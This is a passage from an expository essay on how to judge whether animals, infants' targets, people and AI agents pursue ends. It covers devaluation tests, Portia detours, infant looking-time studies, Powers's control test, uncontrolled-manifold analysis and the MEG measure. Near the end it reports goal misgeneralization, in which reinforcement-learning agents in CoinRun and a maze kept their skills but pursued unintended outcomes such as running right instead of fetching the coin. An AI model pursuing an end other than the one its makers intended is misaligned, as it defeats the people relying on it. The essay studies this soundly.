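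The shift to habit has been hard to reproduce in people. Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five failed attempts in 2018, one of them based on an earlier study that had seemed to find the shift. In 2022, Eva Pool and colleagues published a preregistered experiment across four laboratories that found no overall effect of the amount of training. An exploratory analysis suggested that the effect might depend on how stressed the participants were. People in these experiments train for hours or days on a task they know to be artificial. That may be too little training to form a habit, or they may notice the change in the reward and think about it. Long training can produce habits, at least in rats, but an observer can't infer a habit from the number of repetitions alone.

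### Changing the way and changing the worth

Macfarlane's floor and the plus maze change how the animal reaches the food but not how much it values the food. Devaluation changes only how much the animal wants the food, while the levers stay in place and work as before. Contingency degradation leaves the lever and the food unchanged, but the animal no longer needs to press the lever to get the food.

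| What the experimenter changes | A rat with a fixed habit | A rat pursuing the food |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Releases the rat from the opposite arm | Makes the usual turn and misses the food | Turns the other way and reaches it |
| Makes the food nauseating | Presses as before | Presses less |
| Gives equal food for not pressing | Presses as before | Presses less |

A rat could pass the first test and fail the second. Out of habit, it might find its way to the west arm from any starting point, even when it no longer wants the food there and leaves it untouched. Another rat could fail the first test and pass the second. It might stop pressing a lever as soon as the food made it ill, but know no other way to get the food if the lever jammed when it was hungry.

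Devaluation also helps to identify the end an animal is pursuing, which getting round an obstacle does not. Suppose a rat presses one lever for pellets and another for sugar solution. If the pellets make it ill and it then stops pressing the pellet lever but keeps pressing the other, it had been pressing the first lever to get pellets, not food in general or exercise. Moving Ms Ito to another room likewise helped to identify the delivery robot's end.

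### Does *Portia* plan its detours?

*Portia* is a genus of jumping spiders that hunt other spiders, often by an indirect path. *Scene analysis in the natural environment* describes an early experiment in which prey lay in one of two trays, each reachable only along its own bent metal rod. The spider looked around from a pedestal, climbed down and walked to the rod that led to the prey, even when this meant going in the opposite direction and losing sight of the prey. This would be the kind of detour that the marble behind its ridge could not make.

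Okasha, following the psychologist Louise Barrett, uses the spider *Portia* to warn against inferring planning from detours alone. On Barrett's account, the spider follows a rule of thumb rather than a plan, choosing which way to move at each moment based on whether there are horizontal lines in its field of view. This rule takes it to its prey in surroundings where horizontal lines usually belong to branches that lead somewhere.

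Later experiments make part of that explanation doubtful. Cross, Carvell and colleagues (2020), in *Arthropod Intelligence?*, describe a test in which the spider could see two boxes from a tower, one with lures made from prey spiders and one with pieces of leaf. A separate walkway led to each box, and the tower stood in a tray of water, which *Portia* avoids. To get to the lures, the spider had to climb down and walk away from them to reach the start of the correct walkway. Once the spider had left the tower, the experimenters emptied both boxes. Each spider had one trial and no training. Of 266 spiders, 251 chose the correct walkway.

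Nothing in view still marked the correct side, so if the spiders had steered only by what they could see at each moment, about half should have chosen wrongly. They must have retained some information from the tower. The result extends beyond *Portia*. *Humans, fish, spiders and bees inherited working memory and attention* reports a similar experiment with fifteen species of spider-eating jumping spiders, and all fifteen chose the correct route more often than chance.

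But the information could be very simple. While on the tower, a spider might follow the horizontal lines with its eyes from the prey back to the foot of a walkway, then remember that spot and walk to it. The spiders in the fifteen-species experiment seemed intent on the start of the correct path as they climbed down. So the visual rule may still explain how *Portia* picks a route, if we add a memory of where the route begins. The experiments rule out the visual rule without memory, but they don't show that the spider compares whole routes, as a robot with a map might.

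Researchers also disagree about which explanation should be the default. *Is behavioural flexibility evidence of cognitive complexity?* argues that the starting hypothesis should draw on what biologists know about the animal. Jumping and wolf spiders have the largest brain regions for learning and memory among arachnids, and *Portia* hunts varied prey in varied places, so complex abilities would not be surprising. In the Bayesian terms used for the delivery robot, this argument supports better starting odds but doesn't change how well each hypothesis predicts the detours.

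Other experiments on *Portia* come closer to Dickinson's criteria. Cross and colleagues put spiders on an island in a tray of water. The spiders could leave by leaping or swimming, and the experimenters had chosen at random which method would work for each one. If a spider used that method, they made waves that carried it forward, and if it used the other, they washed it back. Spiders that got across usually used the same method again, and those washed back to the island usually switched. The spiders were therefore sensitive to whether an action had worked, even in a situation new to them, although "repeat what worked, otherwise switch" is again a simple rule.

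In another experiment, a spider saw a lure, a shutter hid it for 90 seconds, and the spider then saw either the same prey or a different species. Fewer spiders attacked if the prey had changed. This shows that they had kept track of what they were hunting, but the experiment isn't a devaluation test, because a spider might also hesitate out of surprise. To run a devaluation test, researchers would have to make one kind of prey unattractive to *Portia*, then put both kinds in the boxes and see which walkway the spider takes.

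## When do people, including infants, see an action as aimed at an end?

The experiments on rats and spiders tested whether an animal pursues an end. Other psychologists have studied which features of a movement lead people to see it as aimed at an end.

The Austrian psychologist Fritz Heider gave an early answer in *The Psychology of Interpersonal Relations* (1958). He asked how people distinguish personal causation, where someone brings about an outcome on purpose, from impersonal causation, where it just happens. Suppose a loose tile slides off a roof towards a man on the pavement. If he steps aside, it misses him. Different circumstances lead to different outcomes, which Heider called multifinality. If a neighbour on the roof is throwing tiles at him, stepping aside only makes her change her aim. The end stays constant while the means vary, which Heider called equifinality, and he thought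 it was the mark of personal causation.

Heider knew that a marble also reaches the bottom of its bowl from any starting point. He distinguished this from personal causation by saying that the factors behind the marble's outcome are spread over the whole system, including the bowl, whereas in personal causation they are concentrated in the person, who compensates for changes elsewhere. This distinction would not exclude a homing torpedo, which also compensates for changes elsewhere. But Heider was mainly describing how people judge, and people do talk about torpedoes as if they were pursuing something, so the torpedo is a serious problem only if his distinction is used to define purpose.

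### Why do infants look longer at a familiar jump?

In 1944 Heider and Marianne Simmel showed adults a film of moving triangles and a circle, and most viewers described the shapes as if they were people. But adults have had years to learn to talk that way. To find out whether children see a goal in reaching the same outcome by different routes before they can talk, Gergely, Nadasdy and colleagues (1995), in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, showed infants a film in which a small circle jumps over a rectangle and touches a large circle on the other side. The small circle sometimes started on the left and sometimes on the right.

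Experiments like this one first repeat the same event until the infant gets bored. Biro, Csibra and Gergely (2007), in *The role of behavioral cues in understanding goal-directed actions in infancy*, describe the rule they used in later versions. A trial ends when the infant looks away for two seconds, and the first phase ends when average looking time over three trials falls below half the average for the first three.

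Gergely and colleagues then removed the rectangle and showed two new films. In one, the small circle made the same jump as before, although nothing was in its way. In the other, it went straight to the large circle.

Infants tend to look longer at things they don't expect. If they had learned only how the circle moves, they should find the jump familiar and look longer at the new, straight path. If they had learned where the circle is going, they should expect it to take the straight path, which is shorter, now that nothing blocks it, and look longer at the jump. The 12-month-olds looked longer at the jump. They seem to have expected the circle to reach the same end rather than repeat the same action, so their expectations followed the distinction between end-invariance and output consistency.

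A general liking for jumps can't explain the first result, because a control group of infants looked about equally long at both endings. They saw the same two test films, but in their first phase the rectangle stood behind the small circle, not in its way, and the circle jumped anyway. Csibra (2003), in *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy*, reports the same pattern in nine-month-olds, with differences significant at the 5% level or better, but not in six-month-olds.

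Csibra and Gergely (1998), in *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations*, think that infants see an action as aimed at a goal only if it is the most reasonable way to reach that goal under the physical constraints. They do not assume that infants attribute beliefs or desires, so an infant may understand that a chicken crossed the road to get to the other side without understanding that it wanted to be there.

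If infants relate these three things, they should be able to work out any one from the other two. Csibra describes a test in which a screen hid the space under the jump. When the screen was removed, 12-month-olds looked longer if there was nothing behind it than if there was an obstacle. The jump was physically possible without an obstacle, so the infants had probably inferred one to make sense of the detour.

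Imitation studies give similar results without relying on looking times. In an earlier study by Andrew Meltzoff, most 14-month-olds who saw an adult switch on a light by touching it with his forehead did the same a week later. Gergely, Bekkering and Király repeated this in 2002 with an adult who was holding a blanket around her shoulders with both hands. Only a minority of the infants copied the head movement. The others apparently understood that she was trying to switch on the light and had used her forehead because her hands were occupied, so they didn't need to do the same.

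### Does the change of route have to be necessary?

In the first jumping film the circle started moving by itself, which might have made it look like an agent. In 1999 Csibra, Gergely and others therefore used an object that flew in from off screen along an arc, like a thrown ball. The barrier varied in height, and the object always just cleared it. Once the barrier was gone, 9- and 12-month-olds again looked longer at the old arc than at a straight path.

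In the control for this experiment, the rectangle hung in the air, leaving the straight path below it open. The object still flew higher when the rectangle was taller. Its movements therefore varied with the circumstances even though the open path made this unnecessary, and the infants showed no expectation about what the object would do next.

Biro and colleagues showed 42 infants aged 12 months another ball hitting the object and sending it into flight. The infants still looked longer at the old arc once the barrier had gone (P < 0.05), so infants of this age can see a goal in an object's movements even when it doesn't look self-propelled.

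Younger infants seem to use a looser standard. In 2005 Kamewari and colleagues showed 6.5-month-olds a person, a humanoid robot or a box going round an obstacle to reach something. The infants attributed goals to the person and the robot but not to the box. Csibra suspected that they saw no goal in the box's movement because it always took the same route. In *Goal attribution to inanimate agents by 6.5-month-old infants* (2008), the box went round the obstacle sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right, and infants of the same age attributed a goal to it. Csibra calls variability the most important behavioural cue for identifying a goal-directed agent.

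But the box could go round either way, and both routes were efficient. Nothing required it to go left on one trial and right on the next, just as nothing required the software agent to write three different patches for the same bug. Biro and Leslie (2007) found something similar with a wooden rod that poked a toy. Older infants attributed a goal to the rod if it moved by itself and had a visible effect on the toy, but six-month-olds did so only if it also varied how it poked.

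Király, Jovanovic and colleagues (2003), in *The early origins of goal attribution in infancy*, suggest that infants may see something that always moves the same way as a non-agent and expect it to keep doing so. They compare it to a dripping tap, which fills the sink without anyone thinking the drops are trying to. In one study they cite, 12-month-olds watched a shape that always took the same path to its target, although a shorter one was open. The experimenters then blocked the shorter path and opened a different short one. The infants looked longer when the shape took the new path than when it kept to its old one.

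A second experiment by Biro and colleagues shows that an unvarying approach reveals little. A yellow circle touched a red one, which then moved in a straight line to a blue one. About half of the 83 twelve-month-olds saw the red circle move at once, as if the yellow one had knocked it. The rest saw it pause for half a second first, as if it moved by itself. The researchers then put an obstacle in the way. Neither group looked reliably longer when the red circle bumped into the obstacle than when it jumped over. The group that had seen the pause did look longer when the circle jumped with no obstacle there.

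After seeing the results, the researchers suggested that the second group saw two possible ends, reaching the blue circle, which would require a jump, and getting away from the yellow one, which would not. They also argued that individual infants hadn't settled on either end, because infants who looked longer at the hop than at the jump also tended to look longer at the hop than at the bump (r = 0.825). I don't think the correlation shows this. Both differences include the time spent looking at the hop, so they would correlate at 0.5 even if the three looking times were unrelated and equally variable, and more strongly if looking time for the hop varied most.

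### Do infants care about the toy or the place?

Amanda Woodward's 1998 experiment separated two possible ends of a reach, the toy and its location, much as moving Ms Ito to another office did for the delivery robot. Infants aged six and nine months watched a hand reach repeatedly for one of two toys, a bear or a ball. Woodward then swapped the toys behind a screen, and the hand reached either along a new path to the old toy or along the old path to the new toy. Infants of both ages looked longer when the hand took the old path to the new toy, as if they had expected it to go for the same toy wherever it was. They showed no such preference when a rod or a mechanical claw replaced the hand.

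The hand always made the same reach in the first phase, so the infants had not seen it reach in different ways. Király and colleagues argue that six-month-olds already know from everyday life that hands reach for things in many ways, but know nothing about claws.

In *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches*, Woo, Liu and Spelke (2023) tested three-month-olds, who can't yet reach for things themselves. In the first phase, some infants saw a person reach for the same object wherever it was, and others saw the person reach to the same place whatever was there. The first group learned that the object was the goal, and the second learned that the place was. Infants who saw only passive movements made neither inference. So even at three months, infants seem to treat whatever stays constant across a person's reaches as the goal.

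Woodward's result may have a simpler explanation, which is that infants who see a hand on a bear many times just associate the two and look longer when the hand is on a ball. Király and colleagues accept that this problem affects every study of this design, and Csibra notes that Woodward's experiment doesn't show that infants think the hand reached *in order to* get the toy. One finding counts against simple association. If the first phase includes only one toy, infants generally don't look longer when the agent later approaches a different one, although they have had just as much chance to associate the agent with the first toy.

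Király and colleagues showed 48 infants an unfamiliar action, the back of a hand pushing a toy to a new spot. After the toys swapped places, 12 of 16 eight-month-olds and 14 of 16 ten-month-olds looked longer when the hand pushed the other toy, but only 7 of 16 six-month-olds did. The experiment met a similar objection from Woodward, that the infants might have been surprised just to see a different toy move. The researchers replied that when a claw moved a toy in the same way, infants did not look longer at the change of toy. This is a fair reply, but the apparent difference between the ages is less secure because it was not statistically significant (P = 0.30).

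### Have other researchers repeated these results?

*Young Children's Understanding of Helping as Increasing Another Agent's Utility* (2025) supports the jumping-circle result. In one experiment, 24 infants aged 12 months watched a figure that either went straight to its object or took an unnecessary detour. They looked longer at the detour, with a Bayes factor (the likelihood ratio used earlier for the delivery robot) of about 324. This is strong evidence that infants look longer at inefficient actions, but it doesn't establish why.

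In a related study of reaching, Cannon and Woodward (2012) reported that 11-month-olds look ahead to the toy a hand has grasped before, even after it has swapped places with another toy. Ganglmayer, Attig and colleagues (2019), in *Infants' perception of goal-directed actions*, tried to replicate this in several laboratories and could not. Their infants looked ahead along the hand's old path, as an observer would if they expected the same movement again.

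The failed replication measured where infants look before an action ends, while Woodward's 1998 experiment measured how long they look afterwards. Daum, Attig and colleagues (2012) found in *Actions Seen through Babies' Eyes* that the two measures can disagree in the same infants. The failure therefore doesn't refute the 1998 result, but it does make it harder to say that infants *predict* that a hand will go to the same toy. They may only notice a mismatch afterwards.

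### Does prompting an attribution justify it?

These experiments show what prompts people to attribute a goal, but they don't test whether the attribution is true. It was false for the jumping circle, because an animator had fixed every movement in advance and the circle could not have responded to anything. Each infant saw both endings, so an infant who expected the straight path was right about one film and wrong about the other.

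The infants had not detected a real goal of the animator's, because the animator wanted to make a film for an experiment, not to reach the large circle.

Okasha cites studies suggesting that people have a built-in tendency, from an early age, to see purposes where there are none. It may have evolved because it helped people survive. Mistaking the wind in the grass for a leopard wastes a few seconds, while the opposite mistake can be fatal. He takes the tendency as one reason to suspect that people project goals onto some of the standard examples of goal-directed processes.

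The infant experiments are compatible with this, but they don't favor it over the view that infants are detecting something real. If varied routes to one end were a reliable sign of a goal, we would also expect infants to respond to them. Most things that behave this way in an infant's ordinary surroundings are people and animals, so the cue may be reliable there and still mislead infants about a cartoon.

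The evidence that leads people to attribute a goal can differ from the evidence that would justify doing so. Infants aged 6.5 months attributed a goal to a box after seeing it go around either side of an obstacle, although nobody had blocked one side to test whether the box would take the other.

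## How can constant ends and varying means be measured?

A measure of how much a system varies its means has to separate *random variation*, which is unrelated to whether the system reaches the end, from *compensating variation*, which offsets changes in the surroundings so that the outcome stays the same.

*A Psychological Perspective on Purpose* uses a car's cruise control as an example. The cruise control gives the engine more fuel uphill or in a headwind and less downhill, so the speed stays near 65 miles per hour. The driver can predict how long a journey will take but not how much fuel it will use. The device detects only the car's speed, not hills or wind.

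The two kinds of variation have opposite effects on the outcome. Suppose the outcome is the sum of what the system does (the action) and what the surroundings do (the disturbance). Then

variance of outcome = variance of action + variance of disturbance + 2 × covariance

The covariance is negative if the action tends to fall as the disturbance rises, and zero if the two are unrelated. Suppose the action and the disturbance each have a variance of 100. If the action varies independently of the disturbance, the outcome has a variance of 200, twice what it would be if the system did nothing. If the action exactly offsets the disturbance, the covariance is −100 and the outcome doesn't vary. The action's variance is 100 in both cases, so an observer who measured only that couldn't tell them apart.

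### How does the test for a controlled variable work?

In *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, Powers (1978) based a test on this difference. He thought organisms act to control what they sense, not to produce particular movements. An observer can therefore find out what an organism controls by disturbing something it senses and seeing whether the organism counteracts the disturbance.

In his simplest experiment, a person moved a handle to keep a bar of light, the cursor, level with a row of dots on a screen. A computer set the cursor's position by adding a slowly changing random number, the disturbance, to the handle's position. The person could see the cursor but not the disturbance. In runs of about a minute, practised people kept the cursor's typical deviation to about 2% of the full range, and the handle's path was almost a mirror image of the disturbance.

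The handle's correlation with the disturbance was normally above 0.99 in absolute value, while its correlation with the cursor was normally below 0.1. A psychologist looking for the stimulus behind the hand movements would probably have dismissed the cursor, although only the cursor could have guided those movements.

Another experiment had four cursors, each with its own random disturbance. The handle moved two of them one way and the other two the opposite way. The person chose one cursor and held it steady while the other three wandered. To find out which one, the observer proposes a cursor and works out how much it should vary if nobody is controlling it. This expected variance, V_exp, is the handle's contribution plus the disturbance's, as if the two were unrelated. The observer then compares it with the observed variance, V_obs:

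S = 1 − √(V_exp / V_obs)

If the cursor varies as much as expected, S is 0. If it varies less, S is negative. Powers reports that S was typically between −4 and −9 for a controlled cursor, so its variance was 25 to 100 times smaller than expected. For the other cursors, S was between −1 and +1 in short runs and close to 0 in ten-minute runs.

Powers also read the scores of −4 to −9 as odds of thousands or billions to one that the person was controlling the cursor. Such odds can't be calculated from S alone, because they also depend on how much data the observer has. His figures for the uncontrolled cursors show that chance produces larger scores in short runs.

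The last step is to check that the system senses the variable. When Powers covered the chosen cursor with a strip of cardboard, the person could no longer control it, while covering the other cursors made no difference.

The observer has to name a variable but doesn't need to know the value the system keeps it at. *Nature of Control*, an online version of the cursor task, suggests keeping the cursor about an inch to the right of its target. The cursor's position then still varies much less than expected, even though its large average distance from the target looks like poor control.

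*Nature of Control* defines the expected variation as what would have happened if the person had done nothing, while Powers defines it as what the same amount of handle movement would have produced if it had been unrelated to the disturbance. Suppose the handle and the disturbance each have a variance of 100 and the cursor has a variance of 4. The cursor's variance is 25 times smaller than if the person had left the handle alone, and 50 times smaller than if they had moved it at random. A low score therefore means something different under each baseline. Someone who moves the handle at random gets an S of about 0 from Powers's formula, but does worse than doing nothing on the other comparison.

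Powers also changed how the handle moved the cursor. In one version, a push near the middle of the handle's range moved the cursor only a third as far as a push near the ends. Most people noticed nothing, and their typical error stayed at about 2%, although the same disturbance now required a different hand movement. In a harder version, the handle worked backwards near the middle. A few people complained that it was broken, but participants got past the reversed region by skipping across it as fast as they could.

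The test could also work outside the laboratory. Marken (2009), in *You Say You Had a Revolution*, imagines using it on a beaver building a dam. The observer might propose that the beaver is trying to silence the noise of running water, then play that noise through a loudspeaker. The beaver may be controlling the noise if it piles material round the loudspeaker until the noise stops, but not if the noise near it just gets louder. Marken points out that psychologists usually look for an effect of what they change, whereas an observer using this test looks for the lack of one. The observer has to keep trying disturbances that should affect the variable, because a single disturbance could fail to affect it for other reasons. Nobody had run the test systematically on dam building when Marken wrote.

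### Which variation leaves the result unchanged?

Movement scientists have a method that uses the natural variation between repetitions of an action, so it doesn't require a deliberate disturbance. Latash (2021), in *Understanding and Synergy*, traces the idea to Bernstein's study of blacksmiths, in which the path of the hammer's tip varied less from blow to blow than the paths of the individual joints that moved it.

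The *uncontrolled manifold* of a result is the set of all combinations of the parts that produce that result. Variation within the set doesn't affect the result, but variation at right angles to it does. *Quantifying Changes in Dexterity as a Result of Piano Training* calls these "good variance" and "bad variance", and Latash writes them as V_UCM and V_ORT. If the nervous system is keeping the result stable, V_UCM should be larger than V_ORT.

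In *Aging differentially affects online control and offline control in finger force production*, 15 young and 14 elderly people pressed on sensors with two fingers so that the forces added up to 10 newtons. Each trial lasted ten seconds, and there were 20 trials in each condition. Suppose that in a smaller experiment, five trials give the forces in the first row of this table. The second row has the same forces for each finger but pairs them differently:

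| Forces in the five trials | Variance of each finger | Variance of the total | V_UCM | V_ORT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (4, 6), (7, 3), (5, 5), (6, 4), (3, 7) | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| (4, 7), (7, 6), (5, 5), (6, 3), (3, 4) | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Each finger averages 5 in both rows. In the first row, the first finger's deviations are −1, 2, 0, 1 and −2. Their squares add up to 10, so the variance over five trials is 2. The second finger has the same variance. If the fingers were independent, the total would have a variance of 2 + 2 = 4. But whenever one finger presses harder, the other presses exactly that much less, so the covariance is −2 and the variance of the total is 2 + 2 − 4 = 0.

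To calculate V_UCM, the variation in the harmless direction, the observer takes the difference between the two fingers in each trial (−2, 4, 0, 2 and −4), squares each difference and halves it. The average of the results is (2 + 8 + 0 + 2 + 8)/5 = 4. The same calculation with the total's deviations from 10 gives a V_ORT of 0, so all the variation lies in the harmless direction.

In the second row, the fingers vary as much as before but independently. The total ranges from 7 to 13, and the variation splits equally between the two directions.

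Powers's formula also applies to the same data. The expected variance of the total is 4. In the second row the observed variance is also 4, so S is 0. In the first row the observed variance is 0, so S has no finite value, but real fingers never keep the total exactly constant. If the observed variance were 0.04, S would be 1 − √(4/0.04) = −9, which matches the best control that Powers reported.

*Altered regularity and stability of multi-finger force production* describes a task in which people pressed with five fingers. The finger forces can vary in four independent directions that leave the total force unchanged, and in only one that changes it. Researchers divide each kind of variance by its number of directions, because otherwise even random variation would seem mostly to preserve the total.

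*Coordinate Dependence of Variability Analysis* criticises the method because the result depends on how researchers describe the movement. For example, the fingers in the second row of the table are independent, but if an observer records the second finger in half-newtons, its numbers double, V_UCM becomes 6.8 and V_ORT becomes 3.2, so the fingers seem to compensate for each other. Nobody would use different units for two fingers, but a movement that combines angles with distances has no natural common unit. Comparing the expected and observed variance of the total avoids this problem, since both are variances of the same quantity.

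A low V_UCM doesn't show that someone is missing the result, either. A person who pressed with exactly (5, 5) every time would have no variance of either kind. Latash reports that certain neurological patients have low stability scores mainly because their V_UCM is low, not because their V_ORT is high. He argues that the extra variation is useful. Someone carrying a full mug of coffee on a beach can bend down for a shell without spilling, because many combinations of joint angles keep the mug upright.

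Researchers disagree about what makes V_UCM larger than V_ORT. On one view, feedback within the nervous system keeps the result stable. On another, called the minimal intervention principle, the nervous system corrects only errors that affect the result, so other errors accumulate. Both views predict the difference, and on both the nervous system compensates to achieve an end, so the disagreement matters little for goal attribution.

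A more serious difficulty is that a system that doesn't compensate can produce the same data. Suppose someone slides a bag along a plank resting on two trestles, stopping to take readings. If the plank and bag together weigh 10 newtons, the trestles could carry (4, 6), then (7, 3), and so on through the first row of the table. The total stays at 10 because the weight is constant, not because one trestle adjusts to the other. A disturbance would reveal the difference. Adding a 2-newton book to the plank raises the trestles' total to 12, but if a motor adds 2 newtons to the total that a person sees on a screen, the person's fingers should ease off to 8.

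Experimenters have disturbed people's movements in this way, and Latash reports that a large part of the corrections does nothing to restore the result. Suppose a disturbance leaves someone pressing with (6, 6), and the person corrects it by going to (3, 7). Lowering each finger's force by 1 newton would have been enough to bring the total back to 10. The person has also shifted 2 newtons from the first finger to the second, which doesn't change the total. One would expect such shifts if the nervous system resists only those changes that affect the result.

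### How well does a goal predict what a system does?

Neither method so far assigns a score to a series of choices, such as the moves of a program in a maze. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose one that does. They start from Daniel Dennett's view that people are justified in ascribing goals to a system when this helps them predict what it will do. Their measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* or MEG, is how much better an observer predicts a system's choices by assuming it pursues a given end than by assuming it chooses at random:

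MEG_U(π) = max over π′ of E_π [ Σ_D ( log π′(D | Pa_D) − log(1/|D|) ) ]

Here π is the system's policy, which gives the probability of each choice in each situation. U is a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome according to how well it serves the candidate end. D is a decision, Pa_D is the information the system has when making it, and |D| is the number of options. E_π is the average over what the system actually does, and Σ_D sums over its decisions.

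The policies π′ are the observer's models of a system that pursues U. For each level of success, the model is the most random ("maximum entropy") policy that reaches that level. The observer therefore assumes nothing about the system except its end and how well it achieves that end. The formula uses whichever model predicts the system best, so a clumsy system can still get a positive score.

MacDermott and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse that goes either left or right. A piece of cheese lies on one side or the other with equal probability, and the mouse can tell which. Suppose it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best model also gives that choice a probability of 0.8, so, with natural logarithms, its average score is

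0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50

A coin toss gives log ½ = −0.69, and the difference, 0.19, is the mouse's MEG. A mouse that always goes to the cheese has a MEG of 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69, the highest possible for one choice between two options. A mouse that always avoids the cheese has the same MEG, because the position of the cheese predicts its choice just as well.

They also tested the measure in CliffWorld, a grid of 40 squares where an agent has to get from one corner to another without stepping off a cliff, while wind sometimes pushes it towards the edge. As they made the agent move at random more often, its score fell towards 0. They then enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four. The score for reaching the goal fell, even though the agent was still acting as well as possible, because more policies would reach an easier goal by accident. But when they searched for the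 utility function that best predicted the agent, the score stayed high, because the agent was heading for the nearest goal squares and its behaviour fitted a narrower end than the one they had given it.

### What if the situation never changes?

Suppose the cheese is always on the left. A mouse that pursues cheese goes left every time, and so does a mouse that always turns left regardless. The table gives their MEG for two candidate ends, getting the cheese and being on the left:

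| | Cheese always on the left: cheese / left side | Cheese on either side: cheese / left side |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mouse that goes to the cheese | 0.69 / 0.69 | 0.69 / 0 |
| Mouse that always turns left | 0.69 / 0.69 | 0 / 0.69 |

When the cheese is always in the same place, both mice get the highest possible score for both goals, no matter how many trials there are. When the cheese can be on either side, the mouse that always turns left gets it only half the time, so assuming that it wants cheese predicts its choices no better than chance.

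MEG also depends on how often the situation changes. If the cheese is on the right in only 1% of trials, the mouse that always turns left has a MEG for cheese of 0.64, close to the maximum, even though it misses the cheese whenever the cheese is on the right. A high average can therefore hide complete failure on the trials that matter most, so an observer should report the changed trials separately.

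Powers's cursor task has the same limitation. He asked people to move the cursor in a slow rhythm of their choice. Without a disturbance, the cursor and the handle moved in the same regular pattern, so an observer could not have told whether the person was trying to produce a pattern on the screen or with their hand. When the disturbance began, the cursor kept its rhythm but the handle's movements became irregular.

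MacDermott and colleagues accept that their score describes a system only in the situations they observe. They suggest that deliberately changing those situations might separate true goals from ones that merely fit the behaviour seen so far, but they leave this to future work. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies the related problem of which actions an observer can't rule out when an AI system's surroundings change and the observer doesn't know how the system models the world.

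Other researchers have adapted or questioned the approach. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) scores a model against what its own abilities would allow. Arghal and colleagues discuss MEG in their study of language-model agents' behaviour and internal representations. They doubt that the assumptions about random errors in related methods hold for such agents. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* concludes that a score of this kind shows only how well a formal model fits a system. MacDermott and colleagues themselves describe MEG as measuring the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides, so a low score may mean only that the observer chose the wrong variables.

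### What does an observer have to choose first?

Each measure requires the observer to settle some things before collecting any data:

| Measure | Candidate end | Disturbances | Baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test for a controlled variable | A variable, but not its target value | Changes that would move the variable if nothing opposed them | Variation expected without control |
| Uncontrolled manifold | A result that depends on several parts | None required | Equal variance in each direction |
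| MEG | A utility function, or variables that one could depend on | None required | Choosing each option with equal probability |

MEG also requires a way to run other policies in the same surroundings, because the observer has to know how well a more random system would have done, and recordings of the system alone don't show that.

If the candidate end is the system's own action, MEG gives higher scores to more consistent output. A program that always gives the same answer gets the highest possible score for the end of giving that answer. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces would reveal little. The end has to be a later result of the output, such as whether the repaired program runs.

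The result also depends on what the baseline includes. Suppose a fan blows unsteadily on a marble in a bowl. An observer who calculates how far the marble would roll on a flat table expects much more movement than occurs, so the marble seems to control its position. If the calculation includes the slope of the bowl, the marble moves as expected and the apparent control disappears. But a calculation that included the thermostat's wiring would make its control of the room's temperature disappear too, so the observer has to decide what belongs to the system and what to its surroundings. Powers's cardboard check helps distinguish the marble from the thermostat, because covering the thermostat's sensor stops it from controlling the temperature, while the marble has no sensor to cover.

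## What happens when the circumstances of AI agents are changed?

An experimenter can change almost anything about an AI agent's surroundings and repeat the test thousands of times. An early experiment of this kind used CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained a neural network to play it by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward. Only the coin earned reward, and in training it was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. For the test, the researchers put it in random places that the character could reach.

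The agent usually ran past the coin to the end of the level. It still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, so it could still play. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization*, which means that the agent keeps its skills in new circumstances but uses them to reach an outcome its makers did not intend.

In training, getting the coin, touching the end wall and going as far right as possible had all coincided. Moving the coin separated getting it from the other two possible goals. To separate touching the wall from going right, the researchers let the character pass through the wall. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept going right every time.

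Counting coins would have hidden much of this. In a follow-up study, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. But a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, so the trained agent probably picked up most of its coins in passing.

"Go right" is also barely a goal, since a rule such as "run right and jump when something is in the way" might produce the same behaviour. The researchers' maze experiment is better evidence. They trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner, and when they put the cheese elsewhere, the agent still went to the corner. Every maze was different, and reaching a corner often requires moving away from it first, so always moving in one direction would not have been enough.

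More varied training changed what the agents pursued. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agent missed it much less often in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level later collected them wherever they were.

Langosco and colleagues also calculated the probability that a path came from a system with a goal. On a small grid, they compared the hypothesis that the system was heading for some square with the hypothesis that it was a "device" with no goal. A path from the usual start to the usual goal got a probability of 0.9999, but a system that had only memorised that path would have taken it too. When the researchers moved the start, the memorising system got stuck, and the probability fell to 0.07. A system that kept going to the goal's old position after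 the goal had moved still scored 0.9999. The calculation can therefore identify a system that pursues the wrong goal, but it can detect a memorised route only after someone changes the starting point.

### Can a language model find its way on a rotated map?

Unlike the agents in these games, which had to learn their goals from rewards, a language model can be told its goal in words. Arghal and colleagues gave OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B a map made of text characters, with one letter for the agent and another for the goal, and told it to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. The model saw the whole map and chose one step at a time.

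The grids had five sizes, from 7 to 15 squares on a side, and six densities of wall, from an open room to a maze without loops. The researchers made ten grids for each combination, 300 in all, and ran the agent ten times on each. They stopped a run once it reached 1.5 times the length of the shortest route. They found that the share of the agent's moves that were on a shortest route fell from 97% in the smallest grids to 79% in the largest, and from 100% in open rooms to 67% in the mazes.

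They then made four altered copies of each grid: a mirror image, one rotated by 90 degrees, one with its rows and columns exchanged, and one with the start and the goal swapped. Each copy was as hard as the original but needed different moves, so a stored list of moves would usually fail. For example, if the shortest route began up, up, right, it would begin right, right, down after a clockwise quarter-turn.

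The agent did about as well on the copies as on the originals. Across 300 pairs of grids, the p-values ranged from 0.31 to 0.95 for differences in success rate and from 0.18 to 0.84 for differences in the share of good moves.

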